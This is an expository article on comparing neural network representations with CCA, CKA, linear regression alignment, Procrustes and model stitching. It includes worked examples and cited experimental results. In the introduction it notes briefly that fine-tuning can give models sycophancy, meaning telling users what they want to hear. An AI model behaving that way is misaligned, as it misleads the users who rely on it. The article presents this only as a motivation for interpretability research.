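# Comparing neural network representations across models with linear regression alignment and model stitching

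## What it means for two networks to represent the same thing

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is good, but it does not specify what the intermediate numbers should represent. Two networks that start from different random weights can therefore learn to classify the same photographs about equally well, yet have internal numbers that look unrelated. The networks may be computing different things, or much the same things in different coordinates. Two common ways to find out are fitting a linear map from one network's internal numbers to the other's, and model stitching, which joins the early layers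 of one network to the late layers of the other and checks whether the combination still works.

Neuroscientists faced the problem first, when they compared brain areas, individuals and species, and later brains with artificial networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) drew on this work in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Within machine learning, the people who most need an answer are researchers who study how models work internally, because they want to know whether findings about one model hold for the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak form of this hope, that models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, that their internal representations converge too. They find less support for the strong form, and that support comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found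 fragile.

The same people also want to see what training changed. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on further data, usually to give it more specific behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that several worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it is useful to compare the model's internals before and after.

### Activations and the representation matrix

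A layer's activation is the vector of numbers the layer produces for one input. Stacking its activations for *n* inputs as rows gives a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns, where *p* is the number of neurons in the layer. Each column contains one neuron's responses to all *n* inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

A second network gets the same inputs in the same order and yields a matrix *Y*. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns, but each row must come from the same input in both. In a language model, a row usually corresponds to one token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a convolutional image network, which applies the same small filters across an image, a row corresponds to one position in one image. Most methods first subtract each column's mean so that a constant offset does not count as a difference.

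The matrix describes the layer only on the inputs used to compute it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models that agree on easy inputs can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### Why neuron 1 need not match neuron 1

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ when their activations are compared neuron by neuron. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and the next layer computes 3 times the first activation minus 2 times the second. An input with activation (5, 1) gives an output of 13. Swapping the two neurons, along with all the weights leading in and out of them, produces a second network. For the same input, neuron 1 now has activation 1 instead of 5, and the full activation is (1, 5). The output weights are now (−2, 3), so the output is still 13, and the two networks agree on every other input as well.

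*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many changes to a network's weights that don't change the function it computes. Some rescale neurons instead of swapping them. For example, if the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes nothing downstream.

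Rotation goes further, because it mixes the neurons. If the next layer multiplies an activation *x* by a weight matrix *W*, then for any invertible matrix *A*

$$(xA)(A^{-1}W) = xW.$$

Rotating the activation (5, 1) by 45 degrees gives roughly (2.83, 4.24), and rotating the output weights (3, −2) by the same angle gives roughly (3.54, 0.71). The output, which is the dot product of the two, is still 13, but neither new neuron corresponds to either old one.

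However, the earlier part of the network must be able to produce the rotated activations. Suppose two inputs reach a ReLU as (−1, 1) and (−1, 2). They leave it as (0, 1) and (0, 2), so later layers can still separate them. If they are rotated a quarter turn before the ReLU, they arrive as (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) and both leave as (0, 0), so no later weights can separate them. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that are equivalent to a linear change after it are permutations combined with positive rescalings. In an experiment on a small image network, they transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Random permutations with rescaling reduced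 accuracy significantly less than random rotations did.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more freedom. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and the only nonlinear step that acts directly on this vector is a normalisation. In many models that step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size, and rotation does not change that size. One can therefore rotate the whole stream, compensate in the weights, and get the same output, as Ashkboos and colleagues described in 2024 and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also explains. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the rotation has to be the same everywhere, from the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, through all the layers, to the final output step. An older normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts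 the vector's mean and so singles out one direction, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the algebra for rewriting it in RMSNorm form. A mismatch between coordinate 40 of one language model's stream and coordinate 40 of another's is therefore not evidence that the two models represent different things.

### The same up to what?

These examples suggest that two representations can differ in certain ways and still count as the same. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this by choosing a set of permitted transformations and calling two representations equivalent if some transformation in the set maps one onto the other. The usual sets can be ordered by how much change they permit.

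| Permitted change | What matching representations still share |
|---|---|
| None | Every number |
| Permutation | Each neuron's responses, in some order |
| Rotation or reflection | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Any invertible linear map | Whatever a linear readout can extract |
| Any invertible function | Only which inputs have different activations |

Measures that treat rotated representations as the same usually also allow the whole representation to be multiplied by one positive constant. Linear maps are often extended to affine maps by adding a constant vector. Allowing a broader class of transformations means ignoring more differences between representations, so "the same" always means the same up to some class of transformations.

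Allowing any invertible function between two representations removes nearly all distinctions between them. Kornblith and colleagues note that some networks are invertible from end to end, so the input can be recovered from any layer. By this criterion, all the layers of such a network represent the same thing, and so do the raw pixels. Barez and colleagues cite a related 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, in which a sufficiently complex map could match even a randomly initialised network to whatever algorithm the researchers had in mind. Allowing only a reordering of neurons is too strict, because separately trained networks are not simply reorderings of one another, as Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) observe from earlier work in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*.

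That leaves rotations and invertible linear maps, about which people disagree. The argument for allowing any invertible linear map is that the next layer can undo it, as the equation above shows. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. First, if a layer has 512 neurons and its activations on 500 images are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns them into any other 500 linearly independent vectors of that length, so all such representations count as identical. Second, scale carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting points tend to share their largest directions of variation. A measure that permits any invertible linear map gives the same score to two networks that agree only on those large directions as to two that agree only on tiny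 ones.

Treating representations as the same when they differ only by a rotation also has critics. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a rotation in this broad sense, since it preserves all distances between images, but Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, object that it destroys the spatial structure an image network relies on. The best choice of allowed maps seems to depend on the purpose. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) treats linear maps as the natural choice for studying how far a model's outputs determine its representations, and the preference for rotations as an answer to different concerns. Choosing the wrong class of maps causes practical problems. Barez and colleagues report that fine-tuning can rotate the direction a model uses for a concept, and that current tools for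 detecting new concepts cannot distinguish this from the model acquiring a new one.

### Two scores for geometry: CCA and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works at the linear rung. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of *X* and a weighted sum of the columns of *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Yv).$$

Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, along which the two networks' activations are most correlated. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is a similarity score, which equals 1 whenever an invertible linear map connects the two representations.

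Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works at the rotation rung, with uniform scaling allowed. It first asks, within each network separately, how similar every pair of inputs is, and then compares the two patterns of similarity. In its linear form, with centred columns, this comes down to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In effect it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whereas CCA counts all directions equally.

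For example, suppose *X* has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and *Y* is the same layer after tripling the first neuron and dividing its outgoing weights by three. The network still computes the same function, and CCA gives 1, but CKA gives 10/√164, or about 0.78. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) ran the same kind of test on real image classifiers, rescaling individual neurons without changing the outputs at all. None of the eight standard measures that returned a value detected the exact equivalence, though Armenta notes that plain CCA would.

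CKA does much better than CCA on a different test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. CKA matched 99.3% of layers correctly, compared with 1.4% for the average CCA correlation. Csiszárik and colleagues explain that CCA gives too much weight to faint, noisy directions. CKA's sensitivity to scale is therefore an advantage on this test, although it was a disadvantage on the other.

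The 99.3% does not hold for every architecture. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the exercise in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, and CKA found the right layer 96% of the time in a standard convolutional network but only 35% in a small vision transformer. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA also depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs, and that with few inputs it can be high even when the representations are not similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which examines claims that models are growing alike, points out that each measure keeps some relations between inputs and drops others, so a rise in one score does not show that the geometry has converged in every respect.

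### Same geometry, or usable by the other network?

CCA and CKA are structural comparisons, in Balogh and Jelasity's term: they ask whether two sets of activations have the same geometry. So are R², the share of variance that a fitted linear map predicts, and orthogonal Procrustes, the best fit by rotation alone. A functional comparison starts from what the activations are for. Csiszárik and colleagues put the question as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" (Klabunde and colleagues use "functional" for something else, the comparison of two networks' final outputs.)

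The two kinds of comparison can disagree in either direction. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. CKA falls, but a network using that representation could discard the extra columns and lose nothing. Conversely, Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of networks that learned several tasks in sequence, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

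Unlike CKA, a functional comparison also has a direction. Network B may be able to use A's activations when A cannot use B's, which lets researchers call one representation better than the other, but only for the task they tested. Balogh and Jelasity add that good task performance alone can mislead, because a map trained only to achieve it may feed a network activations unlike any it normally produces.

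An older way to study activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the network itself uses the property, and that a powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

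Bansal and colleagues consider probes poorly suited to comparing two networks. Early layers hold information that a linear classifier cannot yet separate, so an early layer of a good network will generally score below a late layer of a worse one. Attaching network A's early layers to network B's late layers and fine-tuning all of B's part is too flexible. In their experiments, the result could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. As a compromise, they froze both networks and trained only a small, simple layer between them.

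## Fitting a linear map from one network's activations to another's

Linear regression can compare two frozen networks without joining them. One records the activations of both on the same inputs, fits the linear map that best predicts one set from the other, and measures how much of the target set the map recovers. This takes little compute because it doesn't use the target network's later layers. The fitted matrix can also map other vectors from one network to the other, such as a direction that represents a concept.

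### The procedure

1. Choose one layer in each network. With two copies of one architecture, the natural choice is the same layer in both. With different architectures nothing fixes the pairing, so one usually tries many pairs of layers and compares the scores.
2. Run the same inputs through both networks and store the two activation matrices. Call the target's *X* and the predictor's *Y*. Set some inputs aside for step 5. With text it is safer to set aside whole documents, since neighbouring tokens have related activations and a random split would make the test too easy.
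3. Subtract each column's mean, computed on the fitting inputs only. Some people also rescale. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found this crucial when they aligned image models, because some models' activations vary so little that rounding errors spoil the fit.
4. Fit a matrix *M* so that *YM* is as close as possible to *X*.
5. Apply *M* to the inputs set aside in step 2 and compute R², the share of the target's variance that the map predicts.
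6. Swap the roles of the two networks and fit again.

Ordinary least squares chooses the *M* that minimises the total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of *M*, and the solution becomes

$$\hat M = (Y^{\top}Y + \lambda I)^{-1}Y^{\top}X,$$

which reduces to ordinary least squares when λ is 0. The penalty mostly shrinks the contribution of directions along which the predictor's activations barely vary, where a least-squares fit can easily latch onto noise. One normally picks λ by trying several values on a further held-out portion of the fitting data. Kornblith and colleagues accept that a well-chosen penalty improves predictions on new inputs, but object that it makes "similarity" more ambiguous, since the score now depends on λ as well as on the two networks.

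A least-squares R² lies between 0 and 1 on the inputs used to fit the map, but it can be negative on new inputs, where the map may predict worse than the target's mean would.

### Where the R² formula comes from

For ordinary least squares, R² on the fitting inputs has a simple closed form, which Kornblith and colleagues derive. Assume that *Y* has linearly independent columns and write it as *QR*. The columns of *Q* are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of *Y*, and *R* is an invertible matrix. Substituting this into the solution for *M* makes *R* cancel, and the predictions become

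$$Y\hat M = Y(Y^{\top}Y)^{-1}Y^{\top}X = QQ^{\top}X.$$

This is the projection of each target neuron's responses onto the space that the predictor's neurons span. Whatever the projection misses is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras the squared length of *X* splits into a predicted part, ‖*Q*ᵀ*X*‖², and an error. Dividing the predicted part by the total gives

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert X-Y\hat M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} = \frac{\lVert Q^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

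The formula depends on the predictor only through *Q*, so an invertible linear change to the predictor does not change R². Rotating the target doesn't change R² either, but stretching one of its neurons gives that neuron more weight in the average. Regression therefore accounts for the variance along each direction only in the target, while CKA accounts for it in both networks and CCA in neither.

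### A worked example, and why direction matters

Suppose network A has two neurons and its centred activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Network B doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, which gives (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). A linear map can turn either set of activations exactly into the other, so R² is 1 in both directions, but linear CKA is 0.75. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, and its best fit leaves A's points where they are. The first two points are then each 1 away from B's and the other two are each 0.5 away, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5.

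Suppose B now has A's two coordinates plus a third neuron, with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1. Predicting A from B gives an R² of 1, because B contains A's coordinates. Predicting B from A recovers the first two neurons but none of the third, whose responses are uncorrelated with both of A's coordinates. The squared activations of B's three neurons sum to 2, 2 and 4, so R² is 4/8 = 0.5. The third neuron's activation equals the square of A's first coordinate minus the square of A's second, so A determines it completely, but no linear map can compute it.

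B has more neurons than A here, but R² can also differ between the two directions when the widths are equal. Suppose each network has two uncorrelated neurons, only one of which is shared. The shared neuron carries 90% of the variance in A and 10% in B, so R² is 0.9 from B to A and 0.1 from A to B. The average CCA correlation is 0.5 and linear CKA is 0.11 in both directions. R² from B to A is 0.9 even though half of A's neurons have no counterpart in B, a problem discussed in the next section.

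### When a perfect score means nothing

R² on the fitting inputs is trivially 1 when there are no more inputs than predictor dimensions and the predictor's activations on those inputs are linearly independent. With *n* inputs, each neuron's responses form a list of *n* numbers, and *n* linearly independent lists can be combined into any other list of that length. *Q* is then a square orthogonal matrix, so ‖*Q*ᵀ*X*‖ equals ‖*X*‖ and the formula gives 1 for any target. Centring removes one dimension, so *n* − 1 independent neurons are enough.

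The example with the three-neuron B is such a case. With four inputs and three linearly independent centred neurons, B would fit any centred target perfectly, including random numbers. The R² of 1 from B to A is meaningful only because B contains A's coordinates by construction, so it would also predict them on new inputs.

Scores are also inflated well before this limit. A predictor made of *p* columns of pure noise has an expected R² of about *p*/*n* on the fitting data, so a layer of 4,096 neurons fitted on 10,000 inputs would score about 0.4 even if it had no relation to the target. On held-out inputs such a fit scores around zero or below, which is the reason for step 5.

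### How much freedom to give the map

Restricting the map reduces the number of parameters to fit and also changes what the comparison measures. The table assumes that both layers have 512 neurons.

| Constraint | How to fit it | Free numbers in the matrix | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | One-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation | None, only an ordering | The question is whether individual neurons correspond |
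| Sparse | Least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights | A few per target neuron | Small groups of neurons may correspond |
| Orthogonal | Procrustes | 130,816 | Paired inputs are few, or distances between inputs matter |
| Low rank, e.g. 40 | Regression through a 40-dimensional bottleneck | 39,360 | The networks probably share only a few directions |
| Free affine | Least squares or ridge, plus a constant vector | 262,144 | Inputs are plentiful, or the widths differ |

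The orthogonal case has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of *Y*ᵀ*X* is *UΣV*ᵀ, the best rotation is *UV*ᵀ, and the squared distance that remains is

$$\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*,$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the singular values. In the first example above this comes to 4 + 8.5 − 2 × 5 = 2.5, as before. The distance is the same in both directions.

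In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compared several of these constraints on the same paired inputs, which he calls anchors. He trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of seven pretrained image encoders and seven text encoders, then gave each classifier activations translated from another encoder. He did not train the classifiers any further, so their accuracy depends on how well the translation worked.

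| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | Free affine | Least squares, no constant | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photographs) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Rotations did about as well as unconstrained affine maps, and Maiorca concludes that the encoders are close to rotations of one another. The gap between the two middle columns probably reflects how much plain least squares overfits. He had standardised the activations, so the best constant vector should be close to zero and the affine and linear methods should find the same map. But he solved for the linear map exactly and fitted the affine map by gradient descent, which behaves much like ridge regression when it stops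 short of the exact optimum.

CIFAR-100 results with different numbers of anchors support the same conclusion. With about 300 or more anchors, the orthogonal map had the highest median accuracy. The accuracy of plain least squares dropped sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors, then recovered as more were added. The drop likely occurs because many common encoders have 768 dimensions, and a least-squares fit is least stable when the number of anchors is close to the number of dimensions. It then has just enough freedom to reproduce the anchors exactly, including their noise.

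Rotations do not always fit the target's activations as well as affine maps do. Maiorca also trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then rebuild it, which differed only in their random seed. With 1,000 anchors, affine maps reached a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the target's activations on MNIST, and orthogonal maps reached 0.90. Affine maps also scored higher on the other three datasets, but the rebuilt images were about equally good with both kinds of map.

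Moayeri and colleagues fitted low-rank maps between image models, after reducing each model's activations to their 40 directions of greatest variance. Within several families of models, the matrix was nearly diagonal, so the direction with the third-greatest variance in one model, for example, mapped mostly to the other model's third or one ranked close to it. The matrix was not nearly diagonal among vision transformers trained on labelled images.

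### Early studies that disagreed

The first studies of separately trained networks used the stricter constraints and reached different conclusions about how much such networks share. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Li and colleagues matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose responses correlated with it most. In the first layer, the correlations between matched neurons ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

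When they also required a strict one-to-one assignment, the poorly matched neurons often got much worse matches. They suggest that one network may use six neurons to cover a set of features, such as human faces, where the other uses five, so the sixth is paired with something almost unrelated. To test for matches between groups, they used sparse regression to predict each neuron from a small number of neurons in the other network. They concluded that the networks learn shared low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different individual neurons, and that some rarer features appear in only one network.

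Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave the idea of shared subspaces an exact definition. A set of neurons in one network matches a set in another if linear combinations of each set can reproduce every neuron in the other to within a tolerance ε. To find the largest match, one starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that the other side cannot reproduce, and repeats until no more can be removed. Wang and colleagues found very small matches in almost all convolutional layers and concluded that separately trained networks are less alike than people had expected. In reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) questioned this measure.

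Part of the conflict comes from how strict the definition is. A tolerance of 0.3 allows an error of at most 30% of the length of a neuron's list of responses, or 9% after squaring, so every neuron in the match needs an R² of at least about 0.91. If each neuron in two layers were predicted with an R² of 0.85, the layers would have an overall R² of 0.85 but no match. Removing a neuron from one side also makes the neurons on the other side harder to reproduce, which can lead to further removals.

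Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 that the networks were similar and the measures had failed to detect it. In their layer-matching test, linear CKA was almost perfect. Linear regression found the right layer 45.4% of the time when they added its scores for the two directions, and the average squared CCA correlation found it 10.6% of the time. The number of neurons may account for some of the failures. If each channel at each position counts as a neuron, the first layers of their network have 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A regression on that many neurons of pure noise would already give an R² of about a third.

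The results for transformers fit this explanation, at least for CCA. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models whose layers all have the same width, using 75,804 tokens as inputs. On activations from the residual stream, the average squared CCA correlation identified the right layer 95.2% of the time, linear CKA 73.6%, and regression 36.9%, although regression reached 76% to 84% at three other points inside the layers. So the ranking from the image networks does not hold generally. The test also assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar, which is close to what the earlier studies had questioned.

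Separately trained networks share mainly their largest directions of variation, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two of their CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part of the last layer before the output had about 10 of the layer's 64 dimensions, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which is 10. Such networks will score as similar on a measure that weights directions by variance, but not on one that requires every neuron to match.

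### Aligning very different image models

Moayeri and colleagues applied affine regression to a much more varied set of models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, some trained with labels and some without. They also included several versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to represent both in one shared space. They fitted each map on ImageNet's training images and scored it on the test images. R² was above 0.6 for many pairs, and higher when the two models had a similar architecture or training method. Using more than about a fifth of the training images brought no further benefit.

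Moayeri and colleagues also passed the translated activations to the target model's own classifier and divided the resulting accuracy by the target's normal accuracy. Many pairs scored well, including most maps into CLIP. Maps out of CLIP scored worse, which they attribute to CLIP's relatively few dimensions, which give the linear map fewer inputs to predict from. The score also depends partly on the quality of the source model's activations. Translated activations from transformers trained with labels sometimes gave higher accuracy with the target's classifier than the target's own activations did, so a map can score well without accurately reproducing the target's activations.

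Once a model's activations are mapped into CLIP's space, one can compare them directly with CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "in a tree". This let Moayeri and colleagues use ordinary image models to classify images into categories absent from their training labels. On one task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. However, most models did little better than chance at recognising digits, probably because training on ImageNet rarely requires distinguishing them.

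In one experiment, training the linear map to predict ImageNet labels instead of reproducing CLIP's activations raised accuracy by about 5 points on tasks resembling ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 points on unrelated tasks. A map trained for one task can discard information that the task does not need. Model stitching involves the same choice between training the map on task labels and training it to match activations.

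### Why a linear map can exist at all

Nothing so far explains why the relation between two separately trained networks should be even roughly linear. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in one situation it has to be exactly linear. Their theorem covers models that end in the way most classifiers and language models do. The last hidden layer turns an input *x* into an activation *f*(*x*), each possible answer *y* has its own vector *g*(*y*), and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of their dot product:

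$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y')\big)}.$$

Suppose a second model, with functions *f*′ and *g*′, assigns exactly the same probabilities to all answers for all inputs. Take any two answers *a* and *b*. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio. Taking logarithms leaves

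$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\top} f'(x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\top} f(x).$$

Each pair of answers thus supplies one linear equation that connects the two activations. If the activations have *p* dimensions, one needs *p* such equations. Put the *p* difference vectors of the second model into the columns of a matrix *L*′ and those of the first into *L*. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top} f(x).$$

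The matrix in front of *f*(*x*) does not depend on *x*, so a single linear map connects the two models' activations on every input.

The theorem requires both models to have the same number of dimensions in the last hidden layer and to give identical probabilities, which real training only approximates. There must also be at least *p* + 1 possible answers, with vectors varied enough to make *L* and *L*′ invertible. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 meets this last condition, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 possible next tokens. A standard ResNet-50 image classifier fails it because the model has 2,048 dimensions and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. That gives at most 999 independent equations, so identical outputs would leave at least 1,049 dimensions undetermined. The theorem therefore cannot explain the fits between ImageNet classifiers of that kind, and it does not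 apply to earlier layers in any model.

Roeder and colleagues tested how close real training comes to the theorem's ideal case. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional activations, designed to meet all the theorem's conditions, the average CCA correlation between two models reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For image models trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This result fits the general idea of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because the four models have different widths and different outputs.

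### Aligning with few or no paired inputs

All of these fits require knowing which row of *X* corresponds to which row of *Y*. This is easy for two image models, since both can be shown the same pictures. It is difficult when the networks take different kinds of input, or when the activations were stored but the inputs are no longer available.

With few pairs, one option is to avoid fitting a map. Relative representations, developed by Maiorca and his collaborators, represent each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchors shared across networks. Rotating or uniformly scaling a network's activations leaves these cosines unchanged, so two networks' representations are directly comparable if their activations differ only in these ways. However, a later network must be trained to use the new representations, whereas a fitted map produces activations in the form the target already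 uses.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, aligned networks without paired activations. Their method scales every activation to length 1, so each network's activations form a cloud of points on a sphere, and then searches for the rotation or reflection that best fits one cloud over the other. It measures fit by summing a closeness score between every point in one cloud and every point in the other, which favors placing dense regions on top of dense regions. The search starts from a random rotation and often stops at a poor local optimum, so they ran it 50 times and kept the result with the best fit. A good fit reliably indicated a good alignment, so choosing among the runs doesn't require paired activations either.

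They tried this on pairs of identical image classifiers with 1,024 samples, and measured accuracy after passing the rotated activations to the other network. They compared it with ordinary Procrustes, using all 1,024 points as pairs, and with Latent Functional Maps, an earlier method that uses graphs of neighbouring points instead of pairs.

| Dataset | Procrustes, all points paired | New method, no pairs | Latent Functional Maps, no pairs |
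|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.79% | 96.55% | 27.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.48% | 72.80% | 19.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.51% | 31.20% | 1.42% |

This works only if the shape of the cloud determines a single rotation. Network A's four points in the earlier example form a cross, and a quarter turn puts the cross exactly onto itself, so no method could recover the correct pairing from the points alone. Real activations are less symmetric, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that the search gets harder as the activations become more complex. Finding a decent alignment takes about an hour, and they often still needed some pairs for CLIP and for English and French word vectors. But with very few word pairs, their method matched English and French words much better than the alternatives they tested.

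## Why a good overall fit can miss a change in a few directions

Fine-tuning can give a model one new behaviour and leave the rest of its computation almost unchanged. If the activations change along only one or two directions, a linear map between the two models' activations can still reach an R² of 0.999 or higher, however much the change affects the output. This can happen because the changed directions carry little of the total variance or because the map itself undoes the change. A low R² can also mislead, since two networks can represent the same features even when a linear map predicts one network's activations poorly from the other's.

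### R² counts each direction by its variance

The overall R² is a weighted average over directions. Take perpendicular directions that together span the target's activations. Let λᵢ be the target's variance along the *i*-th direction, and let R²ᵢ be the share of that variance the map predicts. Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up to the total squared error, so

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i R_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

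Suppose network B's activations have a total variance of 100. One direction, *u*, has a variance of 0.1, and nothing in network A correlates with it. A predicts everything else in B perfectly. Predicting B from A then gives an R² of 99.9/100 = 0.999, although R² along *u* is 0.

How much this matters depends on B's later layers. The component along *u* has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. If a later layer multiplies it by 20 and adds the result to an output score, an input one standard deviation above the mean raises that score by about 6.3. If the model converts scores to probabilities with a softmax, this multiplies the odds of the corresponding answer by more than 500. The regression doesn't account for the factor of 20, because that factor comes from weights after the layer being compared.

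Predicting A from B doesn't reveal the difference at all, because B still contains everything in A. Predicting the fine-tuned model's representations from the original's can therefore reveal something that fine-tuning added, while predicting in the other direction can reveal something it removed.

Other scores weight variance differently. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how scores change when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. (The principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.) CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of the component's variance. Normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes, falls in proportion to the variance itself. If the other 99.9 units of variance in the example lie evenly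 along ten directions, replacing *u* with noise lowers CKA to 0.99999 and Bures similarity to 0.999. The angular Procrustes score, which converts Bures similarity to an angle and rescales it, drops to about 0.97, because the angle changes quickly near a perfect match.

### Important features with little variance

Trained networks give some important features much less variance than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer is a simple linear function of the input and the other is highly nonlinear. The network answered both correctly on all held-out inputs, and its final step was the same kind of linear readout for each. In the layer before that step, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. A map that predicted everything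 in that layer except the nonlinear feature would score about 0.95, but it would lose the information needed for one of the network's two tasks.

This imbalance also distorted comparisons between networks. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA, those trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks. This is partly because networks tend to give more variance to whatever they learn first. Training on the hard task first reduced the imbalance.

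Cloos and colleagues tested how much of a representation must be matched to get a high similarity score. They started with random noise of the same shape as recordings from monkeys' brains and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity to the recordings. As the score rose, they checked which principal components the noise had captured and whether a classifier could decode task information from it, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. When they optimised for CKA or linear regression, the noise captured the low-variance components only at very high scores. In one dataset, both scores could approach 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. Cross-validated ridge regression had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

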